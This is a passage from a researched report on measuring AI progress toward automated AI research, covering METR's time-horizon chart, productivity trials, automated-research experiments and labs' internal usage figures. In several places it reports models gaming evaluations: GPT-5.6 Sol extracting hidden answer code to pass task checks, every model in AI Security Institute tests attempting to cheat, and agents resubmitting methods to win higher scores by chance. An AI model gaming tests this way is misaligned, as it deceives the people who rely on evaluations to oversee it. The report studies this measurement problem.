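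The gap may be partly an artefact of how METR fits its curves. METR fits a separate *β* for each model, so a few unexpected results on short or long tasks can tilt that model's curve and widen the gap between its 50% and 80% horizons. Nguyen and Fithian found that a single *β* for all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than separate ones on 11 of 12 scores. With a shared *β*, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, and both double at the same rate. This fixed ratio is an assumption, but the better predictions support it, so one model's 27 minutes is weak evidence that reliability has stalled.

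### The easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that assumption in October 2026 with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which models solved it, and replaced METR's straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve.

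The curve was close to straight over most of its length but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is barely harder for AI than one that takes a few minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve by hiding some groups of related tasks, fitting it to the rest and predicting the hidden results. On average, the curve did better than the straight line on all 12 scores. Most of the improvement came from models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their horizons moved outside METR's margins of error.

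They also corrected for repeated attempts at the same task, which give almost the same information. If a model's attempts at a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%, so eight attempts at one task provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight different tasks.

The flat stretch affects estimates of how long a task GPT-4 could do, but it does not explain the acceleration. Nguyen and Fithian's method also scores each model's ability without converting difficulty into hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. METR's straight line averages over tasks of every length, and the flat stretch covers only some of them. So the chart's labels in minutes may be wrong in places, but a bend in the chart still reflects a change in how fast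 the models' estimated ability is growing. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that such scales lack equal steps, and this objection still applies to the ability scores. Kwa and colleagues' results also show the kind of break he described. On METR's scale, success rates jump at a task length of about one minute, where one collection of tasks ends and another begins. GPT-4 had passed that point by March 2023, so the jump may distort comparisons between GPT-4 and earlier models but is unlikely to have caused a change in pace between o1 and Opus 4.5.

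### Why the 2026 figures are so uncertain

The objections about long tasks and cheating are more serious for the newest models. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. If the model solves most of the longest tasks, the curve could cross 50% almost anywhere beyond them.

This happened with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, more than twice the figure for Opus 4.5 less than three months earlier, but the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end is no higher than the estimate for Opus 4.5, and the high end is 12 times that estimate. Lee quotes David Rein of METR stressing that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

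*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a member of METR's staff, describes the tasks behind that estimate. Only 19 were longer than eight hours, and for many of the long tasks, the time a person would need was guessed rather than measured. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least once and 4 reliably. This is direct evidence that the model could do some work that takes people more than a day, but it can't show whether the horizon was 8 hours or 40. In the original version of the post, the author guesses that the true horizon will pass 100 hours by the end of 2026 and doubts that METR will be able to build tasks long enough to check.

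METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the enlarged task set as already "nearly saturated". When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it reported a horizon of at least 16 hours. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with those tasks.

METR may also underestimate what people can do with the models. It runs them with its own simple software, whereas programmers use products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement in AI coding during 2025 came from these products rather than the models. If so, METR's chart leaves out part of the progress.

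Cheating creates a different problem. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that the model sometimes got past a task's automatic checks without doing the work. In some attempts it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* gives the three horizons that METR calculated:

- about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure
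- about 71 hours if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about a year and a half of progress at a doubling time of four months. GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly behind Opus 4.6, which came out in February, on the strictest count and far ahead of any trend on the most generous one.

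None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure could make the horizon too short, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts could make it too long, if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

Cheating could also have affected earlier results. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in July that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. If newer models cheat more often and METR misses some of it, the trend will look too steep. But to account for all of the change of pace before 2026, undetected cheating would need to have inflated Opus 4.5's horizon 2.4-fold relative to o1's. None of these critiques shows an effect that large for a 2025 model.

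The faster doubling since 2024 is therefore well supported for software tasks that a program can check. The 89-day figure is much less certain, and around four months is a safer estimate of the doubling time. The old set of tasks can't show whether the pace has risen again, stayed the same or fallen in 2026.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, tried to extend the measurement by adding more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. It covers public models. Some capabilities have continued to improve exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. That is evidence against a slowdown in this kind of work, but exponential growth can be steady, so it is not evidence of a second acceleration.

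For the longer tasks, METR again relies on estimates of how long people would take, because timing enough professionals on jobs that last days or weeks is slow and expensive. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship between human time and difficulty may not remain a straight line beyond the earlier range of task lengths. If the long tasks include another range where difficulty barely rises with human time, models could get through it quickly and progress would appear to speed up.

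### Tidy tasks and real work

The most common objection to the chart is that METR's tasks are too tidy. They come with complete instructions, need little outside context and have results that a program can score. Witkin points out that they involve no other agents, that few require careful use of a limited resource, and that few penalize mistakes. Lee notes that in a real workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, goals may change, and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

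Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make work messy, such as a novel situation or the need to coordinate with others in real time, and gave each task one point for every feature it had. Each extra point lowered the models' success rate by about 8 percentage points, after allowing for task length. But models improved as quickly on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates in both halves rose by about 40 percentage points from the start of 2023.

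This comparison supports the trend only for moderately messy tasks. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored more than 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so the comparison does not cover the kind of work that matters most for automating AI research.

Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes from public software projects, and found a shorter doubling time of about 70 days. They suspected that the time estimates for the easiest tasks were too low. Notes from the Circus also reports that OpenAI dropped the benchmark in February 2026 after finding that all the frontier models it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. The benchmark therefore adds little support for METR's trend.

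*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work, and that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. The horizons are certainly shorter. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours was 46% in October, up from 23% in March. But with METR's formula and a *β* of 1, that rise would amount to a doubling time of four to five months.

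How long a task AI can finish depends heavily on how precisely the task is specified. MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, asks agents to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing its source code. The original program defines exactly what the new one must do. Agents can now complete some MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report*.

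Agents do much worse when they have to find improvements that experts have missed. METR tested this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

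METR calculated an "expenditure horizon" instead of a time horizon. This is the budget at which people and AI achieve the same improvement, and AI is better value only below that budget. METR estimated that each 1% reduction in training time takes people about 16 hours of work, which costs roughly $2,500. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%.

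This measure avoids several problems with the time horizon by giving credit for partial progress and including the cost of experiments. But it rests on a single contest, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. Still, the results show that a long time horizon on well-specified software tasks does not guarantee that an AI will help much with research near the limit of what experts know.

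The November update tested judgement more directly. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks are hard to train for because no program can easily check the results. Choosing a new research direction has the same problem, and its results may take months to appear.

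Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of claims about rapid AI progress, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short. The results are a reason not to assume that METR's doubling time applies to all of AI research. They are less useful for predicting how long the weakness will last, because models could improve a lot at designing evaluations and still score zero.

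## Experiments on AI coding and AI-run research

A time horizon describes what a model can finish on its own. It doesn't show how much faster people work with a model's help, because they also have to write instructions, wait for output, check it and fix mistakes. The best way to measure AI's effect on their speed is a randomized trial, in which people are randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on a job. METR's trials found that AI slowed programmers down in early 2025 and probably sped them up later that year, but the method then stopped working because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. In other experiments, AI agents carry out a whole piece of research. They do very well when a computer can score their work and much worse when it can't.

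### The slowdown of early 2025

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. On average, the programmers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

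Each programmer listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each job. When they could, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or finished pieces of work, which can rise with AI even if nobody gets more done. This study instead measured how long the programmers took to finish jobs they had defined before the coin flip.

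The 246 jobs took about two hours each, and they took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still estimated that it had saved them 20%. Outside experts' predictions were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The programmers could predict which jobs would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6, but they misjudged the difference AI made. That difference is hard to notice because nobody does the same job both with and without AI. Some said AI made the work less tiring, and they may have mistaken ease for speed. Polls that ask a lab's staff how much AI speeds them up depend on the same kind of judgement. But the gap measured in 2025 can't be used to correct those polls, because people may misjudge newer tools by a different amount or in the other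 direction.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, already knew their code very well, and worked on large and complicated projects. The AI was unreliable, so they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up over years. Screen recordings showed that with AI, they spent less time writing code and looking things up, as a share of the total, and more time prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its work.

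Several of these reasons would not apply to a new project or to unfamiliar code. Earlier experiments had found that AI cut the time for set exercises by 21% and 56%. In the experiment that found the 56% cut, programmers built a very basic web server, a task that is probably common in AI models' training data. So even in early 2025 the slowdown applied to a particular kind of work, and the best models' time horizons have since grown more than tenfold.

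### Why the follow-up broke down

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026).

| Trial | Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
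| From August 2025 | 10 from the first trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025 | 47 new | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

An 18% cut in time makes a programmer about 1.2 times as fast. The returning programmers are the better comparison with early 2025 because they are some of the same people. However, both new intervals include no effect, and METR considers the results an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping.

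The main problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

One programmer avoided submitting jobs to the trial if they would take 20 hours by hand but AI could finish them in two. Suppose a programmer has one job like that and ten ordinary two-hour jobs on which AI saves 10%. All eleven would take 40 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a saving of 50%. If the programmer holds back the large job, the trial will show a saving of only 10%.

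METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. This assumes that programmers can tell which tasks AI speeds up most, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt their judgement. But they only need to rank the tasks roughly correctly, even if they misjudge the size of the benefit. METR adds that the problem affected a minority of programmers and tasks, which limits the bias, though the missing programmers may be the ones who use AI most.

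Other faults make the results harder to interpret. Some programmers gave up on tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several agents at once or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken. Some also chose different kinds of work when they had agents, so the time saved may not match the value gained.

METR's progress report for December 2025 to February 2026 states more firmly that recent models "cause material acceleration". The measured times alone do not establish that, since the intervals include zero. The direction of the bias and what participants told METR make the claim more convincing, but neither shows how large the speedup was.

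### Comparing one model with another

METR considered several new designs, including shorter trials with higher pay and trials in which everyone does the same task. It tried a version of the same-task design in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026), a pilot published in November. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which gives an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, from June.

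People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This design avoids the worst problems of the second trial because everyone could use AI and participants couldn't hold back the tasks where AI helps most.

However, this comparison no longer measures how much faster people work with AI than without it. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast at this task as they would be alone, Fable 5 would make them about 3.6 times as fast, but if Opus 4.6 made no difference, Fable 5 would make them about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot also used a single task with a clear numerical goal. It is good evidence that four months of model development made a practical difference to people doing this kind of work, but it provides little evidence about work without such a goal.

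### Research with a score

Anthropic tests each model it releases on a similar task, which the model does without human help. The model is given code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

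The human reference is the time a researcher needs to reach a modest speedup, not the best a person could do with more time, so these figures don't mean that Mythos Preview is 13 times as good as a researcher. The ratio also exaggerates the difference in running time saved. Code that runs 3 times as fast takes 67% less time, while code that runs 52 times as fast takes 98% less.

The result also depends on how much waste the starting code contains. In the NanoGPT speedrun, where volunteers had already removed most of the waste, the best models gained only 1% to 1.5%. Anthropic's task is still good evidence of rapid improvement, because every model starts from the same code. But a lab's own training code is probably closer to the speedrun's code than to the unoptimised code in Anthropic's task, since the lab's engineers have good reason to make it fast.

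Anthropic has also tested agents that had to design their own experiments. Their research problem was how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. Anthropic scored the results on a scale from the weak supervisor's own performance (0%) to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers (100%). Two researchers reached 23% in about a week, while a group of Claude agents reached 97%. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, and used about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

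In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 agents on a wider range of problems. The agents were used to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as deceiving users, agreeing with users' mistakes, or obeying disguised harmful requests. Kirchner works at Anthropic, Chen was on its fellowship programme, and Wen is at the University of California, Berkeley.

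1. Five agents work on one kind of behaviour at the same time. Each reads earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposes a training method.
2. Another AI model checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.
3. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip.
4. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks and checks that it has not become worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.
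5. The agents see the score and try again, for up to 48 hours.

On each benchmark, a method is scored by how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result it closes. A method that raises a model from 60% to 80% closes half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares (the *n*th root of the product of *n* shares), so a method that brings no improvement on just one benchmark scores zero overall.

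The agents made progress on all ten problems. Their top methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, so they had not merely learned to pass the given tests.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any scores, so they couldn't fix a method that failed on one benchmark or damaged the model's other abilities, whereas an agent whose method scored zero could try another. Every human idea scored zero on three of the seven problems.

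The agents' result also benefited from chance, because it was the best of roughly 150 scored methods and scores vary randomly. If all 150 were equally good, the highest score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating.

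The result is better evidence that agents can search through many methods cheaply than of how agents compare with people, and the study does not treat it as a direct contest between the two. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results, so they did not seem to need expert guidance once someone had defined the score.

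Another test was closer to what a frontier lab does. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. However, it was trying to raise that particular score, whereas Anthropic's full training has to serve many other purposes too.

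### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions with no score to optimize. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the tables of data given to a model have changed in character.

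An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on model use, and further credit for experiments. It then had to write a paper on each question that was good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agent's two papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When Kirgis and colleagues surveyed 11 collaborators beforehand, 9 expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

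The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable and resembled the original researchers' early ideas, but the agents tested them poorly. They used small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, treated weak negative results as conclusive, and moved on to less interesting claims. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

Both agents could ask another AI model to review their drafts, but it never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

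This result calls for caution because it is based on two papers. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some of the team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they disclose this as a possible bias. Conference reviews are also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

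But these papers were not borderline. Both reviewers were confident in their scores, and the AI reviewer, which had no competing paper, listed many of the same flaws. When one question was repeated with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in the company's own agent software, the agent failed in similar ways. It found a better dataset but spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

A larger gap in the design is that no person attempted the same job in six days. The original researchers worked for months and used far more computing. They helped choose budgets they thought would be enough for a single question, but nobody tested whether a skilled researcher could write an acceptable paper within them. The experiment therefore shows that the agents fell well short of a top conference's standard, but not how they compare with a person given the same resources.

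There is still little evidence from newer models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers "No", based on early results from InnovationEval, a test by Epoch AI. Epoch AI also tried six models, including the two with the highest scores on the ECI, on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

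### Why a score matters so much

Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, as did Kirgis and colleagues, so a difference in models can't explain why one set of agents succeeded and the other failed. The two studies did differ in the feedback agents received and in the standard of success.

| Experiment | Feedback during the work | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training-code task | Running time and correctness checks | Time a skilled researcher needs for a 4-fold speedup |
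| Chen and colleagues | Benchmark scores after each 30-minute training run | Ideas that researchers could not test or revise |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Written reviews by AI | Standard of a top conference |

An agent that can score its ideas quickly can make up for poor judgement by testing many and keeping the best. If only one in a hundred of its ideas works, testing 150 gives it a 78% chance of finding at least one that does, compared with 1% if it has to choose one idea and build a paper on it. The agent can also use scores to decide when to give up on an approach, which the agents with open questions failed to do. And labs can use such scores in reinforcement learning, so models get more practice at this kind of work.

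Written criticism was less useful because the agents could not tell which parts mattered. The AI reviewer listed the most serious flaws among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. A better reviewer might give agents something closer to a score. It is too early to say whether current AI reviewers could do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

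Bad research may also go unnoticed when there is no reliable score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI safety work includes many tasks that are hard to supervise, where people and agents could miss the same errors and become confident in a wrong result. Experiments on such work are slow and expensive because they need reviewers who know the subject extremely well. This is partly why there are many more results for tasks that a program can check.

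Models' judgement may be improving too. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn during a session with Claude, and asked several models what they would have done next. A Claude model that could see how each session ended preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, this does not show that the models have better judgement than its researchers. The rise between models is more informative, though it relies on one Claude model grading another. However, in METR's November tests, Kinniment and colleagues found that models still could not design useful evaluations.

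How much this weakness slows AI development depends on how much of the work has a clear score. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is work that agents do well. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of frontier development needs open-ended research. If Anthropic is right, agents could greatly speed up a lab's work even if they can't write a good conference paper.

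### From one task to a whole lab

No published experiment has measured how much AI changes the pace of a whole lab. METR's trials timed individual jobs, and the tests of agents scored single projects. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September, it asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. Its evidence included five tasks that it ran over ten working days, including a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun. METR had to infer the effect on the company from results like these.

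A direct test would have a lab choose teams at random to work without AI for several months. That could slow a company in a race with its rivals, and many researchers would presumably object, as METR's programmers did. The comparison would also be less clear because teams share code, so those without AI would still benefit from tools that other teams built with it.

Shared computing power would cause a different error. If AI lets one team prepare twice as many experiments, that team can run them by taking a larger share of the lab's chips. But if every team does the same, experiments have to wait for chips. A trial on a few teams could therefore find a large speedup that would shrink once the whole lab used AI.

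## The labs' own records of automated coding and research

No experiment has measured how much AI speeds up a whole lab, but the labs record how much of their code AI writes, how long their agents run, and how often the agents finish what a researcher asked for. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published some of these figures in 2026. AI's share of the work has risen steeply, and OpenAI's agents finish about twice the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that they did in March. The measures closest to research progress have moved much less. OpenAI and Google both track how quickly their models are improving, and neither company's figures show the pace coming close to doubling.

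### Code written by AI

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Anthropic says the share was in the low single digits before it released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI writes 50% of new code at Google. At Google DeepMind, AI writes more than 75% of working code, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. These figures cover different organisations and different kinds of code, so they don't form a single trend.

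AI's share of the code also doesn't show how much more work gets done. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. If she now writes 20 and AI writes 80, AI's share is 80% but the total is still 100. If she still writes 100 and AI adds 400, AI's share is again 80%, but the total is now 500.

Anthropic therefore also counts the lines of code that each engineer adds per day. This number was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

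Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would probably never have spent that much of an engineer's time on them, so the estimate overstates the time saved.

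Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as quickly as Claude writes it. It already has Claude review every proposed code change, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. Many of its staff believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is about equal now, though some disagree.

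Observers disagree about what the labs' heavy use of AI for code means for the future of research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes two views. Some observers see the labs' use of AI as a sign that fully automated research is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Knowing how much of the work AI does without a person's help makes it easier to judge between these views.

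### Work that AI leads

The share of code that AI writes can be much higher than the share of work it does independently. Google DeepMind's records show that AI writes 75% of the company's code, but staff delegated only 11.9% of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) entirely to an agent in September 2026, up from 7.5% in April. People still had to edit the other 88%.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index attempts to measure how independently Claude works across all of the company's AI research and development. At level 4, Claude leads the work under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that level 4 work rose from under 1% of the total in February to 26% in August. It disclosed that its own models made the ratings.

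A modest improvement in the models could produce a rise that steep within a few months if many kinds of work were already close to moving from "Claude helps" to "Claude leads". The ratings also depend on a model's judgement of who led, and that is hard to define when a person sets the goal, an agent does the work and the person then asks for changes.

Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it is compatible with a modest speedup. If the work Claude leads took no human time, people would have only the other 74% to do, so they could get through about 1.35 times as much work in the same time. The gain would be larger if AI also sped up the work that people lead, which the 26% does not measure.

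### Agent time and spending at OpenAI

OpenAI has published much more detail, in two reports on its own use of agents released in September and November 2026. The reports count everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. OpenAI values these researchers' use of agents at the prices it charges customers.

| Value of agent use per researcher per day | Mid-August | September | October |
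|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

The August figures come from OpenAI's first report, and the later ones from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The median quadrupled in about two months. This shows that researchers want to use agents more, but it doesn't measure how much they benefit from them. Researchers don't pay these prices themselves, and switching to a more expensive model would raise the total even if the agents did the same work.

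OpenAI also counts agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of an agent's running time. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. By October the figure was 5.7 per researcher per day, 11 times as high as in May. By then, more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at peak times.

Agents' running time is easy to mistake for output. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of "research output" for every day its researchers worked. That figure counts running time, so an agent that runs all night and fails adds as much as one that runs all night and succeeds, and an agent that learns to finish the same job in half the time adds less. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* likewise reports a 124-fold rise since December in the typical research employee's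 "output", which almost certainly means text the agents generated, since the context is agent usage.

The September report also includes signs more closely tied to research. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although OpenAI points out that its computing power had also grown a lot. Researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal technical support channels. Attendance fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. The drop in requests for help is indirect evidence, but it is harder to inflate than running time, because researchers who got useless answers from an agent would presumably have gone back to asking colleagues.

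### How often agents finish a research task

The most informative records show whether agents succeed. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify researchers' sessions as successes or failures, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. If agents clearly succeed on 40 of 100 tasks, clearly fail on 40 and have uncertain outcomes on 20, this method gives a success rate of 50%, though the true rate could be anywhere between 40% and 60%.

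The September report also showed that over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. According to OpenAI's estimates in the November report, the rate at which agents finished tasks on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

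Anthropic reports a higher success rate for Claude, 76% in May 2026 on the most open-ended tasks its staff gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude took about two hours to find the setting responsible, which would normally take two to three days. But Anthropic's 76% and OpenAI's 46% can't be used to judge which company has better agents, because Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are, OpenAI sorts them by length, and a Claude model judged whether Claude had succeeded.

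Both companies' judges can also miss failures. Anthropic counts a session as successful if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction, but a user may not notice a mistake until later. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's staff complained that work that looked complete could contain errors that took a lot of effort to fix.

OpenAI's success rates also vary widely by type of work:

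| Type of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), another iXBT article, gives the figures for technical questions and training environments. AI does best on coding benchmarks, yet code for running and serving models is at the bottom of the list. One likely reason is that such code has to work inside a large existing system, whereas a benchmark task usually comes with everything the agent needs. The types of work may also differ in length, which would explain some of the spread.

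This spread makes the rise since March harder to interpret. Suppose researchers give agents only monitoring and serving-code tasks, and the agents always succeed on 79% of the first and 25% of the second. If monitoring grows from 10% of the tasks to 40%, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47%, even though the agents have not improved. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of its gain, and it found in its September report that monitoring and technical help were among the uses that had grown most.

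However, researchers were also giving agents higher-level work than before, which should lower the success rate. OpenAI could separate these effects by publishing the trend for each type of work, or by giving old and new agents the same sample of past requests. Without that data, the doubling is good evidence that agents finish more of what researchers now ask of them, but weaker evidence of how much the agents have improved.

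### Sixteen minutes or nine hours

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses the labs' data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He looked for the length of task on which agents succeed 80% of the time. It was about nine minutes in Google DeepMind's data and about 16 minutes in OpenAI's, after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. On METR's chart, it is four hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

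Naam estimated the newest models' horizons from their ECI scores. Among the models METR had tested, a gain of five ECI points went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. This rule of thumb predicts horizons of roughly nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's internal figure, and roughly six hours, 41 times Google's.

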